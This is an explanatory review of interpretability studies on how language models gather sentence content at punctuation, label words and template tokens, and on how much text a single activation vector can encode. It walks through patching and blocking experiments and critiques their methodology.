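Setting activations to zero puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and some of the results look like artifacts of that state. In GPT-2, keeping only the question mark after layer 4 gave high accuracy. Zeroing only the periods gave low accuracy, even though that run kept the question mark and all the words.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. They tested this by keeping the question mark, zeroing the periods and restoring different proportions of the other tokens. Accuracy was high with one in 15 restored and fell as they restored one in five, one in two and four in five. The softmax is a plausible cause. Zeroed positions still receive attention, but they all supply the same constant vector, while each restored word supplies its own content, which competes with the question mark's.

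The same thing happens at layer 7. The model answers correctly when only the periods are kept and the other tokens, including the question mark, are set to zero. Yet accuracy is low when only the question mark is set to zero. A sufficiency test on an almost empty text therefore does not establish how the model works when all the words are present.

The pattern across layers raises a similar doubt. The question mark is sufficient after layer 4, insufficient after layers 5 and 6, and sufficient again from layer 7. Layers add to the residual stream, so information that was complete after layer 4 should normally still be there after layer 5. In DeepSeek, punctuation passes both tests only after the first layer, which has a single attention step. It would be odd for a summary of several facts and rules to be finished that early, particularly as the next layers don't pass.

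Zeroing can also hide a real effect because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing component (self-repair). Chauhan and colleagues say this is why they test sufficiency as well as necessity. Self-repair might make punctuation look less necessary in DeepSeek and Gemma than it normally is, but it cannot explain the strange order of the layers.

### Swapping the first period

Patching avoids most of these problems because it replaces one natural activation with another. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first period of a text with one from another text, then measured how often the model answered as if it had read the other text. In GPT-2, this rate peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it stayed just above 20% in the early layers, jumped to around 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20%. In Gemma, patching the period made almost no difference.

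Patching a period in the middle of the text at the last layer cannot affect the answer, because no later attention layer can carry the change forward. Any agreement measured there would therefore occur without the patch. If DeepSeek's 20% agreement in the later layers is this baseline, the period's effect at layer 4 is about 40 percentage points.

The researchers ran the same test on the words of the first sentence, excluding its period. Patching the words worked well in the early layers and then lost most of its effect. In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this drop occurred at the same depth as the peak effect of patching the period. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as information moving from the sentence to its period during the first layers. The second sentence and its period followed a similar pattern. This match in depth is their best evidence that periods act as summary positions.

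However, the peak is narrow. If later layers kept reading the fact from the period, patching should keep working after layer 4. Chauhan and colleagues expected either this or a gradual fall in accuracy when they zeroed the periods, but found neither. The peak could be narrow because heads in the next layer read the period almost immediately and pass its content on toward the answer. The period would then hold the fact only briefly.

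Zeroing the periods did damage from layer 0, well before the layers where patching them had the greatest effect. Part of that damage probably comes from losing the boundary signal rather than the sentence's content. Massive activations are a less likely cause, since in GPT-2 they occur only at the first token.

### Rules with "if" and rules with "all"

Models may process different kinds of statements differently. Chauhan and colleagues also patched single words within rules. In rules such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activation at "happy" with that of "great" from another text. GPT-2 switched to the new conclusion in about 50% of cases when they patched the first layer, but in only about 5% by layer 6. DeepSeek's rate started at around 30% and dropped at about layer 4, and Gemma's started at around 25% and dropped at about layer 7. After these layers, patching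 the word had little effect, so the models must already have moved the relevant information to other positions.

For rules such as "All blue things are nice", the rate never fell below about 40% in any model, and in DeepSeek and Gemma it was the same in every layer. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models return to the word in every layer. This is doubtful because, as noted above, a patch in the last layer cannot reach the answer, so the 40% rate there must be agreement that would occur without the patch. If the rate is the same in every layer, the patch may never have had any effect. The results for "if" rules are easier to trust because the rate changes with depth. A proper comparison of the two kinds of rule would subtract the rate without a patch from each.

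### Differences between models

The three models differ in so many ways that their results cannot isolate what makes a model rely on punctuation.

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Context length in tokens | 1,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Fine-tuning | all weights | LoRA | LoRA |
| Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | 27%, 96% | 44%, 93% | 45%, 96% |
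| Layers where punctuation is necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | none |
| Effect of patching the first period | peak at layer 4 | peak at layer 4 | negligible |

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that small models with short context windows compress information early, while models with longer windows spread it over more tokens. They rank the windows from shortest to longest as GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma, but their table of model properties gives DeepSeek the longest window, so the order of the windows does not match the order of the results. They also mention that Gemma was trained by distillation, meaning it learned to imitate a larger model. This may help explain its results, but with only one distilled model it is a guess.

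Fine-tuning is another possible cause. It updated all of GPT-2's weights, while the other two models used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Fine-tuning could therefore have changed how GPT-2 processes text throughout the network, and GPT-2 had the most to learn because it started below the accuracy of random guessing. It is unknown whether its periods already collected facts before fine-tuning. The sentiment results don't have this weakness, because Tigges and colleagues used GPT-2 and Pythia without fine-tuning them.

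The two studies also differ on scale. Tigges and colleagues expect summaries to matter more in models with longer contexts, while Chauhan and colleagues find that punctuation matters less in their larger models. Both could be right, since a model that can handle long texts may be tested on short ones. A model built for 16,000 tokens may not need summaries in a prompt of a few short sentences.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comma and period patching of Tigges and colleagues in a model substantially larger than Pythia-2.8b, and the newer work on rules used smaller models. Reconstructing text from periods and removing punctuation from prompts are different tests and cannot replace such a replication. The effect of commas on sentiment is well supported in one model of 2.8 billion parameters, but its size in today's largest models is unknown.

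### Where to place a probe

These findings matter to researchers who read information from a model's activations, because they have to choose which token to probe. As Tigges and colleagues note, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that language models also represent truth linearly, so a linear probe might be able to tell whether a model treats a statement as true.

In "Paris is the capital of Germany.", the period is the natural candidate for where the model stores truth information, because the complete statement and its end are both available there. If truth information is partly stored at punctuation, as sentiment is in Pythia-2.8b, a probe that uses only content-word positions could miss some of what the model later uses.

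Probing only at the period may miss information in some models. Patching the period had almost no effect in Gemma, and in GPT-2 small the sentiment of a short review gathered at a noun. A probe that fails at the period might succeed at the last word or at a later mention of the subject. It makes sense to train probes at several positions, then patch the positions where they succeed to find out which the model uses.

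The layer matters as well. Tigges and colleagues examined 27 examples with negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", in GPT-2 small. Measured along a direction found by clustering, the sentiment at the negated word switched between positive and negative in 96% of cases between the first and tenth layers. A probe would therefore have detected the word's usual meaning in the first layer and its meaning in the sentence in the tenth. Sentiment directions from the toy prompts also transferred best to real reviews near the middle of the model. Even at the right token, a probe for the content of a clause is therefore more likely to work there than in the first layers.

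## Label words and template tokens in few-shot prompts

Content can also gather at the answer word of a worked example. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, in front of a new case. The model picks up the task from them without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. This prompt has four demonstrations:

> Review: The jokes fell flat. Sentiment: Negative
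>
> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: I loved every minute. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: The plot made no sense. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: I wanted my money back. Sentiment:

A competent model continues with "Negative". The source tokens here are the words of the four solved reviews. "Negative" and "Positive" are label words, while "Review:" and "Sentiment:" are template tokens, which recur in every example. A label word and the colon before it can both attend to the whole preceding review, just as a comma can attend to its clause. The model has to predict the label at the colon, so computing the review's class there is useful.

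### Label words as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that information from the demonstrations moves in two stages. In the shallow layers, label words gather information from the text before them. In the deep layers, the final position (the last colon in the film prompt) takes information from the label words to form the answer. They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The models classified sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions, usually with one demonstration per class.

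The hypothesis came from a saliency score, which combines how much a head attends to a token with how much that attention matters:

$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

The matrix $A_{h,\ell}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on the task, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If a head gives "flat" a weight of 0.5 and the error changes by 0.2 per unit of weight, the product is 0.1. Each entry roughly estimates how much the error would change if the layer's heads stopped attending from one position to another.

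Wang and colleagues averaged these scores over three groups of token pairs. In shallow layers, scores were high from text to label words and low from label words to the final position. In deep layers, the scores from label words to the final position dominated. Both groups usually scored above the average for all other pairs, but that average is easy to exceed because it includes many pairs with no reason to matter, such as "jokes" and "money". It also includes most links that involve template tokens, so the comparison cannot show whether label words matter more than the colons beside them.

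To test the first stage, the researchers blocked label words from attending to any earlier token, in either the first five or the last five layers. Blocking them in the first five layers changed the model's answers most, while blocking them in the last five made almost no difference. Blocking randomly chosen other words also made almost no difference. The architecture partly explains the contrast between early and late layers, since only layers 47 and 48 can use what a label word gathers in layer 46. The comparison with other words in the same early layers is better evidence that label words are special.

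Blocking can also disrupt the format of the answer without changing which label the model prefers. In one news example, the model's five most likely next tokens were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After blocking in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A", but "World" was still the most likely of the four permitted labels.

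For the second stage, Wang and colleagues compared the final position's attention to each label word with the model's answer. In deep layers, the attention predicted the answer with a score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only a correlation, but they also multiplied the attention to each label word by a factor learned from four extra examples per class, which raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.90% to 68.64%. This shows that attention to label words can change the answer, but because the factors were trained to improve accuracy, the gain is weak evidence of how much the unaltered model relies on these positions.

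### Keeping only labels and template

Wang and colleagues also tested whether label words can replace the reviews. They ran the model on the demonstrations, kept the activations at the label words and template tokens in every layer, and discarded the rest. The new case could then attend only to what they had kept.

| What the new case can attend to | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J answers that match the full prompt | GPT2-XL accuracy |
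|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 56.82% | 100% | 51.90% |
| Activations at labels and template | 55.59% | 89.06% | 45.04% |
| Activations at random words and template, best of 20 selections | 52.34% | 71.10% | 41.72% |
| Activations at random words and template | 31.51% | 49.03% | 39.96% |
| Text of labels and template only | 40.83% | 53.45% | 38.77% |

GPT-J lost only 1.23 points without the words of the demonstrations, while GPT2-XL lost almost 7. In the last row, the model processed the labels and template without reading the demonstration texts. GPT-J scored nearly 15 points lower in that test than with the stored activations, so those activations must contain some information from the texts.

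The 55.59% is a result for label words and template tokens together, and the test does not separate their contributions. The activations at label words were not enough by themselves. Without the template, the model favoured common words such as "the" over any label. Wang and colleagues suggest that the template indicates what kind of answer to give, but "Sentiment:" also comes after the review and could hold the review's class.

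The best of 20 random selections of words reached 52.34%, only 3.25 points behind the label words. Random guessing would average about 29% on these four tasks. The full demonstrations bring GPT-J 27.7 points above that level, the label words 26.4 and the best random selection 23.2. Some ordinary words therefore hold much of the information needed for these tasks. However, the researchers picked this selection because its answers best matched those from the full prompt, and a typical random selection scored barely above guessing. The label words gave the same answer as the full prompt 89% of the time, against 71% for the best random selection. They are reliable places to find the information, but not the only ones. Part of their advantage may be that they list the permitted answers, which random words do not.

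### Template tokens and stopwords

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) later tested the other tokens in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They divided demonstrations into template tokens, stopwords (punctuation and words such as "and") and content words. They let the model process the whole prompt but prevented the new case from attending to one of these groups. The table shows average accuracy on six classification tasks with four demonstrations, and how many points it fell with each intervention.

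| Hidden from the new case | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% | 73.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Content words | −3.8 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Stopwords | −2.5 | −2.9 | −0.8 | −4.3 |
| Template tokens | −32.8 | −33.5 | −22.8 | −32.7 |

Hiding the content words from the new case lowered performance very little, although they carry nearly all the meaning of the demonstrations. To find out whether the models used these words, Bai and colleagues deleted them from the prompt. Llama 33B then scored 70.4%, against 80.1% when the words were present but hidden. Across four models, the difference ranged from 5.5 to 17.9 points. The new case couldn't attend to the content words in either run, so when they were present, their information must have reached it through other tokens. Some of the loss may instead come from the odd-looking demonstrations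 that deletion leaves, such as "Review: . Sentiment: Negative".

The label words stayed visible in all these tests. The results show that the models need template tokens even when they can attend to the label words, but not whether template tokens matter more than label words.

The large loss from hiding the template also doesn't measure how much content the template stores. On news topics, Llama 2 7B fell to 0.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, so it must often have produced something other than the expected label. Its average accuracy was 59.4% when it could read only stopwords, but 37.9% when it could read content words as well. Leaving the content words visible without the template seems to have lowered accuracy in itself.

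The template helps partly because of its wording and repetition. Bai and colleagues replaced phrases such as "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings. Llama 13B's average fell from 70.4% to 49.3% when every demonstration used the same strings, and to 24.3% when each used different ones. Llama 33B's average fell less, from 81.6% to 68.2% and 64.2% respectively. Repeated tokens may help the model match the parts of one example with those of another.

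### The token before the label

The colon in "Sentiment:" can hold the class before the label word appears. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) compared how well different tokens represent the text before them. For each of 512 texts, they found the 64 nearest neighbours twice, once using the activation at a token and once using a separate model built for comparing texts. A large overlap between the two sets means the activation represents the text well.

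In Llama 3 70B, the token before the label did best. Its representation formed within about the first 28 of 80 layers, and label words did worse at every stage that mattered. Cho and colleagues then found heads that copy from this token into the label word. When the researchers replaced the correct label with a wrong one, almost the same number of heads copied, so the copying doesn't depend on whether the label is correct. If "Positive" followed "The jokes fell flat", it would receive the content of the negative review just as "Negative" would. Similar copying took place between other neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't seem specific to few-shot prompts.

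The label still affects the result. A classifier trained on activations at the token before the label identified the class more accurately at correct labels and less accurately at wrong ones. Cho and colleagues suggest that the copied content and the label's meaning reinforce each other when they agree and interfere when they conflict. This could help explain why a few wrong labels in a prompt often do little damage.

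They also blocked each step in all layers of Llama 3 8B, which had 68.55% accuracy with four demonstrations. In the table, the final token is the one just before the answer.

| Attention blocked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the token before the label to the demonstration's text | −30.60 points |
| From the label word to the token before it | −3.42 points |
| From the final token to the label words | −10.22 points |
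| For comparison: no demonstrations | −17.90 points |

Blocking the copy into the label words reduced performance about a fifth as much as removing the demonstrations did. The label words may still have held substantial information, because they could attend directly to the demonstration's text. Even a label word without any class information shows the model which answers are possible.

Blocking the final token from reading the label words removed 57% of the benefit of demonstrations, so the rest came through other routes. One of these may run from each token before a label to the next such token, but blocking all of those links lowered performance by only about 1.6 points. The first row is harder to interpret, because blocking the tokens before the labels from reading the texts hurt performance more than removing the demonstrations did. The blocked prompt must therefore have misled the model.

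### A key and a value at each label word

These results do not show what a label word stores or how the model picks the right one. Gao and Gao studied this in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, mostly with invented labels. For example, in the film prompt, "bar" could replace "Negative" and "foo" could replace "Positive", so the model would have to learn from the demonstrations what each label means. Their prompts separated the sentence from the label with an arrow instead of "Sentiment:".

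Each label position works like an entry in a lookup table. For example, when the label "bar" follows "The jokes fell flat", its position would have "negative review" in its key and "bar" in its value. An attention head at the final arrow has a query that represents the class of the new sentence. If that sentence is negative, the query matches this key, and the head copies "bar".

To separate the effects of keys and values, Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the labels or only in one sentence. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. The figures below are for Qwen. The last two columns show the effect of patching only the keys or only the values that eight strong reading heads use at the label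 positions.

| Change to the prompt | Total effect on the margin | Eight heads' keys | Eight heads' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels throughout | −7.18 nats | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 nats | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Swapping the labels acts through the values, while changing a sentence's class acts through the keys. This separation is clear, but these eight heads account for only part of each effect. Their keys account for about a fifth of the effect of changing a sentence's class.

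When Gao and Gao patched the keys and values at the label positions across a broader range of layers, 21 to 29 of Qwen's 36, the margin changed by −2.35 nats, or 82% of the effect of changing the sentence. The label tokens were the same in both prompts, so the difference must have come from the sentence. For this task, most of the sentence's effect is relayed through the label words.

Patching the label positions in every layer would be much less informative after a label swap. Gao and Gao prove that if two prompts differ only at those positions, replacing all the keys and values there with the other prompt's reproduces that prompt's answer exactly in any transformer, even an untrained one. Their evidence therefore comes from patching some of the layers, or patching keys and values separately.

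In a control, replacing a sentence with a different one of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In the film prompt, "The jokes fell flat" and "The ending was dull" would have nearly the same effect. The label position may store more about the sentence, but little besides its class affects the answer in this task.

About twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class into the residual stream at the label position. Each attends from that position to the words of the label's own sentence and adds to the same direction. A single direction is enough for two classes, with one class at each end. No head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together account for between 64% and 92%. This differs somewhat from the results of Cho and colleagues, where the label word copies from the token before it.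 Both mechanisms could exist, and the studies used different models and prompt formats.

Gao and Gao also tested features that the models could not learn to classify words by, however many demonstrations the prompt contained, such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters. When they added a direction for the missing class by hand at both the label positions and the final position, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of the two places had little effect. The later heads can therefore use the class when it is present in both places, even if the model failed to compute it.

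### How the final position finds the right label

About ninety heads in the upper layers read the label positions. In Qwen, two earlier heads supply much of their query. Patching only these two heads from a prompt whose new sentence belongs to the other class produced 40% of the effect of changing the sentence itself.

The reading heads use ordinary softmax attention, so Gao and Gao expected their attention to the matching labels to follow a simple formula. It can be written as a ratio:

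$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{k\,e^{a}}{e^{s} + r + (N-k)}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to matching labels, and $1-m$ is the share that goes elsewhere. $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $k$ is how many belong to the same class as the new case. A non-matching label scores 0, a matching label scores $a$, and the attention sink at the first token scores $s$. The weight on the remaining tokens is $r$. In the film prompt, $N$ is 4 and $k$ is 2. With $a = 2$, $s = 3$ and $r = 0$, the matching labels get 40% of the head's attention. If $s$ drops to 1, they get 76%.

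The formula follows from the definition of softmax, but it can predict a head's attention on new prompts only if the head's constants stay the same from prompt to prompt. On prompts with twelve demonstrations and two to six classes, fitted constants predicted the attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. With eighteen demonstrations, they predicted too much attention to the matching labels for over 90% of heads. A head seems to give matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention, which is split among more labels as examples are added.

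Qwen lowers the sink's score when a label appears more than once. It retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads pass this information to the final position. This signal lowers the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in the three strongest reading heads. When no label repeats, these heads put most of their attention on the sink and copy little from the labels.

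Models can use label words without this repetition signal, as in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, where each label appeared only once. The strength of the signal varies by model. When no label repeated, Llama still produced one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Training may produce the repetition signal when reading the labels would sometimes be a mistake. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on two versions of an artificial task. The signal did not appear when the labels always gave the right answer, but it did when demonstrations without repeated labels were useless for predicting the answer. Four of five training runs learned the second version, and all four developed the signal.

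Another group of 24 heads works against the most recent label, correcting the reading heads' bias towards later examples. Removing this group nearly tripled Qwen's margin, but the model then tended to predict whichever label came last.

### From the reading heads to the answer

Gao and Gao next measured how much of a class flip's effect passes through the reading heads. A class flip replaces a demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class. With rare words as labels, the flip lowered Qwen's margin by 1.80 nats. Patching only the output of the top twenty reading heads at the final position lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the full effect. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", the share was 57%.

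About a quarter of those 1.08 nats reached the logits through later attention heads, about 40% through late MLPs, and the remaining third or so directly. These are routes out of the twenty heads, so they don't explain the missing 40% of the class flip.

Gao and Gao did not trace that 40% directly. The most obvious source is the roughly seventy other reading heads, which this patch left unchanged. A later search for additional heads gives this some support. It found four reading heads outside the top twenty, two more heads that help represent the new sentence, and two that read the arrows in the demonstrations.

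Another experiment suggests that many small contributions also matter. The researchers kept 79 heads and the late MLPs at the final position, and replaced the other heads' output there with output from other prompts. About 60% of the original margin remained. Much of the loss came from hundreds of early heads with tiny individual effects. Also keeping 110 heads found in a search that used real words as labels raised the margin above its original level. But these results concern the whole margin, so they cannot show which heads carry the rest of a class flip.

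The top twenty reading heads carried the entire effect in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. So many heads are needed partly because each has a limited effect. In Qwen, no head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But strengthening a few heads couldn't fully replace the others, so the heads probably also supply different information.

### Models and tasks covered

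Gao and Gao's paper is a new preprint, and its most detailed evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-4B. The main experiments use base models (not trained to follow instructions) with three to four billion parameters. The prompts contain short sentences, usually from two classes, and most tests use at most twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The heads identified in the base Qwen3-4B remained important in its instruction-tuned version.

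Some steps are less certain in the models other than Qwen. In the test that located the keys, changing a sentence's class moved the margin by only 0.23 nats in Llama, compared with 2.87 in Qwen. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels had the expected effect on behaviour only in Qwen.

The model already associates a real label word such as "Negative" with bad reviews before it reads the prompt. Gao and Gao separated this association from what the model learns in the prompt by comparing normal labels with swapped ones. In Qwen, the margin was 5.40 nats with normal labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. Half the sum, about 2.9 nats, is the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.5 nats, is the effect of the words' meaning. In the film prompt, a correct "Negative" could therefore depend almost as much on the word's ordinary meaning as on the four solved reviews.

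Wang and colleagues got similar blocking results with labels unrelated to their classes, so their main finding doesn't depend entirely on what the label words mean. They studied only classification, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues also tested translation and question answering, but label words have no obvious equivalent in tasks where every answer is different.

### Task vectors and function vectors

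In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors, and Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors. Both groups looked for a summary of the demonstrations at the end of the prompt. According to Bai and colleagues, the two groups extracted activations from the last tokens of a few-shot prompt and put them into a prompt without demonstrations. The model then performed about as well as it did with all the demonstrations.

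For the film prompt, such a vector would represent the task of labelling reviews by sentiment. It would apply to any new review, whereas the position of each label word holds the class of one review. Later heads could read the label positions and build a description of the task at the final position. A successful transplant does not show that this happens, because the description would end up at the final position however it was built.

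Gao and Gao compare task vectors to the signal that two heads write at the final position in Qwen. Both are compact vectors that later heads use. But the signal represents the class of the new sentence, so it should change when "I wanted my money back" is replaced with "I would watch it again", while a task vector should stay the same because the task has not changed.

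## How much of the text can be recovered from one position

In Gao and Gao's prompts, a label word passed on little besides the class of its sentence. But the vector at that position has thousands of numbers and may contain much more of the sentence than the answer depends on. In principle, a vector could hold much more text than a decoder probe can recover from the vector a model actually produces, and the probe may recover much more than the model uses.

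### The capacity of a single vector

A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, because 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 3,855 tokens, or several pages of text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, write the bound on the number of tokens $L$ as

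$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $b$ the bits per dimension and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The formula treats all tokens as equally likely. Ordinary prose is more predictable than that, so a model that can guess part of it needs less from the vector. On the other hand, the bound assumes that the model can tell apart any two vectors that differ in a single bit, which is unrealistic.

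To find out how much text a real model can decode from one vector, Kuratov and colleagues placed a trainable vector in front of a text and froze the model's weights. They then adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the model predict the text that followed. Each text got its own vector, trained for up to 5,000 steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for long texts and the larger models. A text counted as recovered if the model correctly predicted more than 99% of its tokens, given the vector and the correct tokens before each one.

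| Model | Dimensions | Longest book passage, in tokens | Longest random word sequence, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 128 | 141 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

Vector size isn't the only limit on how much text can be recovered. Pythia-2.8b, the model from the party prompt, has larger vectors than Llama-3.2-1B but recovered only a quarter as much prose. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that newer models use their vectors more fully because they are better trained.

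Llama-3.1-8B recovered about twice as many tokens of prose as of random words, but the amount of information was nearly the same. The researchers measured how much the vector reduced the text's cross-entropy, the number of bits the model needs to specify the text. The average reduction was about 4,870 bits for book passages and 4,540 for random words. The model can reproduce a text completely if it needs fewer bits than this. For longer or less predictable texts that exceed this limit, the vector still removes about the same number of bits and leaves the rest uncertain. Fan fiction published after the models' training gave almost the same results as old books, so memorization doesn't explain them.

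A reduction of 4,870 bits is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. The vector takes up slightly more storage than the 1,568 tokens do as plain text, but it uses fewer positions and therefore fewer entries in the KV cache. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B can reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 of them.

### Proto-tokens

In those tests, the model saw the correct earlier words while it predicted each new one. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) instead gave a frozen model only two learned vectors, which they call proto-tokens. The first, $e$, appears once, and the second, $m$, fills all the remaining positions. The model has to produce the whole text in a single pass, with one word or word piece at each position.

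Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of prose in this way. When a single vector was repeated at every position, Llama-3.2-1B got only 45% of tokens right in two-token texts. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may need one of the two vectors as an attention sink. When all texts shared the same $m$, only $e$ could carry text-specific information, yet Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced up to 362 tokens. Because the copies of $m$ differ only in position, ordinary attention heads must be able to retrieve hundreds of different tokens from a single earlier position.

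*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov, 2026) examines what the two vectors contain in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers used software to write nine paraphrases and six misspelled versions of each text, then optimized a pair of vectors for every version. In two-dimensional plots, versions of the same text clustered more clearly by $m$ than by $e$. This evidence is mostly visual, and the researchers leave a proper measurement of grammar and meaning to later work.

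They also tried to pull $e$ towards a sentence embedding, a vector from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. A weak pull left the two vectors almost unrelated, and a strong one made them more similar but badly damaged the reconstruction. It worked better to require only that the $e$ vectors of different texts be as similar to each other as their sentence embeddings are. A vector can therefore contain the exact wording of a text without resembling a standard summary of its meaning.

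### Why optimized vectors say little about commas

Gradient descent produced each of these vectors over thousands of steps, with the complete text as its target. A model reading a comma has only a single pass in which to write the vector, using weights trained to predict the next token in every kind of text. The optimized vectors also enter at the bottom of the model and so affect the keys and values in every layer, whereas information gathered at a comma by layer 10 is available only to the layers above.

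The optimized vectors would also be difficult for a model to learn to write. When Kuratov and colleagues started the search for the same text from different random points, the resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and points on a straight line between two solutions produced errors. Mezentsev and Oseledets had more success connecting solutions with curves, which they see as a reason to think a network could learn to produce proto-tokens directly. According to Kuratov and colleagues, trained encoders typically compress no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss, far fewer than the optimized vectors can hold.

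### Rebuilding a sentence from its period

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) study the vectors that models produce in ordinary use. They took the residual stream at the period that ends a text and trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. They repeated this for seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b, at five layers in each, from the first to the last. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right and in the right place.

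| Text before the period | Example | Information, in bits | Exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object sentence | The spy helped the poet | 16.6 | 100% |
| List of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber | 25 to 41 | typically above 85% |
| Complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer | about 50 | typically above 50% |

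The information column is calculated from the vocabulary of the test texts. The short sentences had 80 possible nouns in each of two places and 16 possible verbs, which makes 80 × 80 × 16 = 102,400 possible sentences. Picking one of them takes 16.6 bits, slightly less than picking one token from a vocabulary of 131,072. The decoder had already learned the five-word sentence pattern, so it only had to identify two nouns and a verb to get a perfect score. Its training data also included 80% of all possible sentences, though none of the ones in the test.

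The lists are a harder test because five different nouns from a pool of 300 can form more than two trillion lists, and the decoders trained on 100,000. Each list contains 41 bits of information, about 7 of which come from the order of the nouns. In the example of a complex sentence, the four nouns, two verbs and time word (one of three) contain about 35 bits. The adjectives and the choice of sentence pattern add perhaps 15 more.

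A score of 50% on complex sentences understates how many words the decoder recovers, because one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. The example has eight words that vary, so a decoder that got each one right 92% of the time, independently, would reproduce about half of such sentences. Still, exact reconstruction drops from 100% to little more than 50% in some cases as the content rises from 17 to about 50 bits. Either the period loses detail as sentences get longer, or the decoders needed more training. Natural sentences draw on tens of thousands of words and are often longer than these, so a period probably does not preserve them word for word.

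The decoder reconstructed the short sentences with 100% accuracy from every layer, including the first. At the first layer, the period has attended to earlier words only once, before those words have exchanged any information with each other, so it must hold a mixture of separate words. The decoder can probably tell the subject from the object because different heads attend to different distances and write in different directions. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't require any analysis of what the sentence means, and a model can satisfy the presence condition for a summary position just by copying.

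### Word order and grammar at the period

McCoy and colleagues also studied the form in which the period stores a sentence. For each sentence they built an artificial vector as a sum with one term per word:

$$\hat{x} = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the word and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so "spy" as subject gives a different result from "spy" as object. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ convert the sum to the size of the residual stream. The researchers fitted all of these to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the real vector at the period, then gave $\hat{x}$ to the decoder they had trained on real vectors.

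The test depends on what counts as a role. In one version, a word's role was its position counted from both ends of the sentence. In another, it was the word's place in the grammar, such as an adjective that belongs to the subject of the main clause. For complex sentences, the positional version consistently gave better reconstructions. This could have been because the decoder's task was to write the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis. The positional version still worked best. They conclude that the period mainly records the sequence of words, from which a decoder can work out the grammar.

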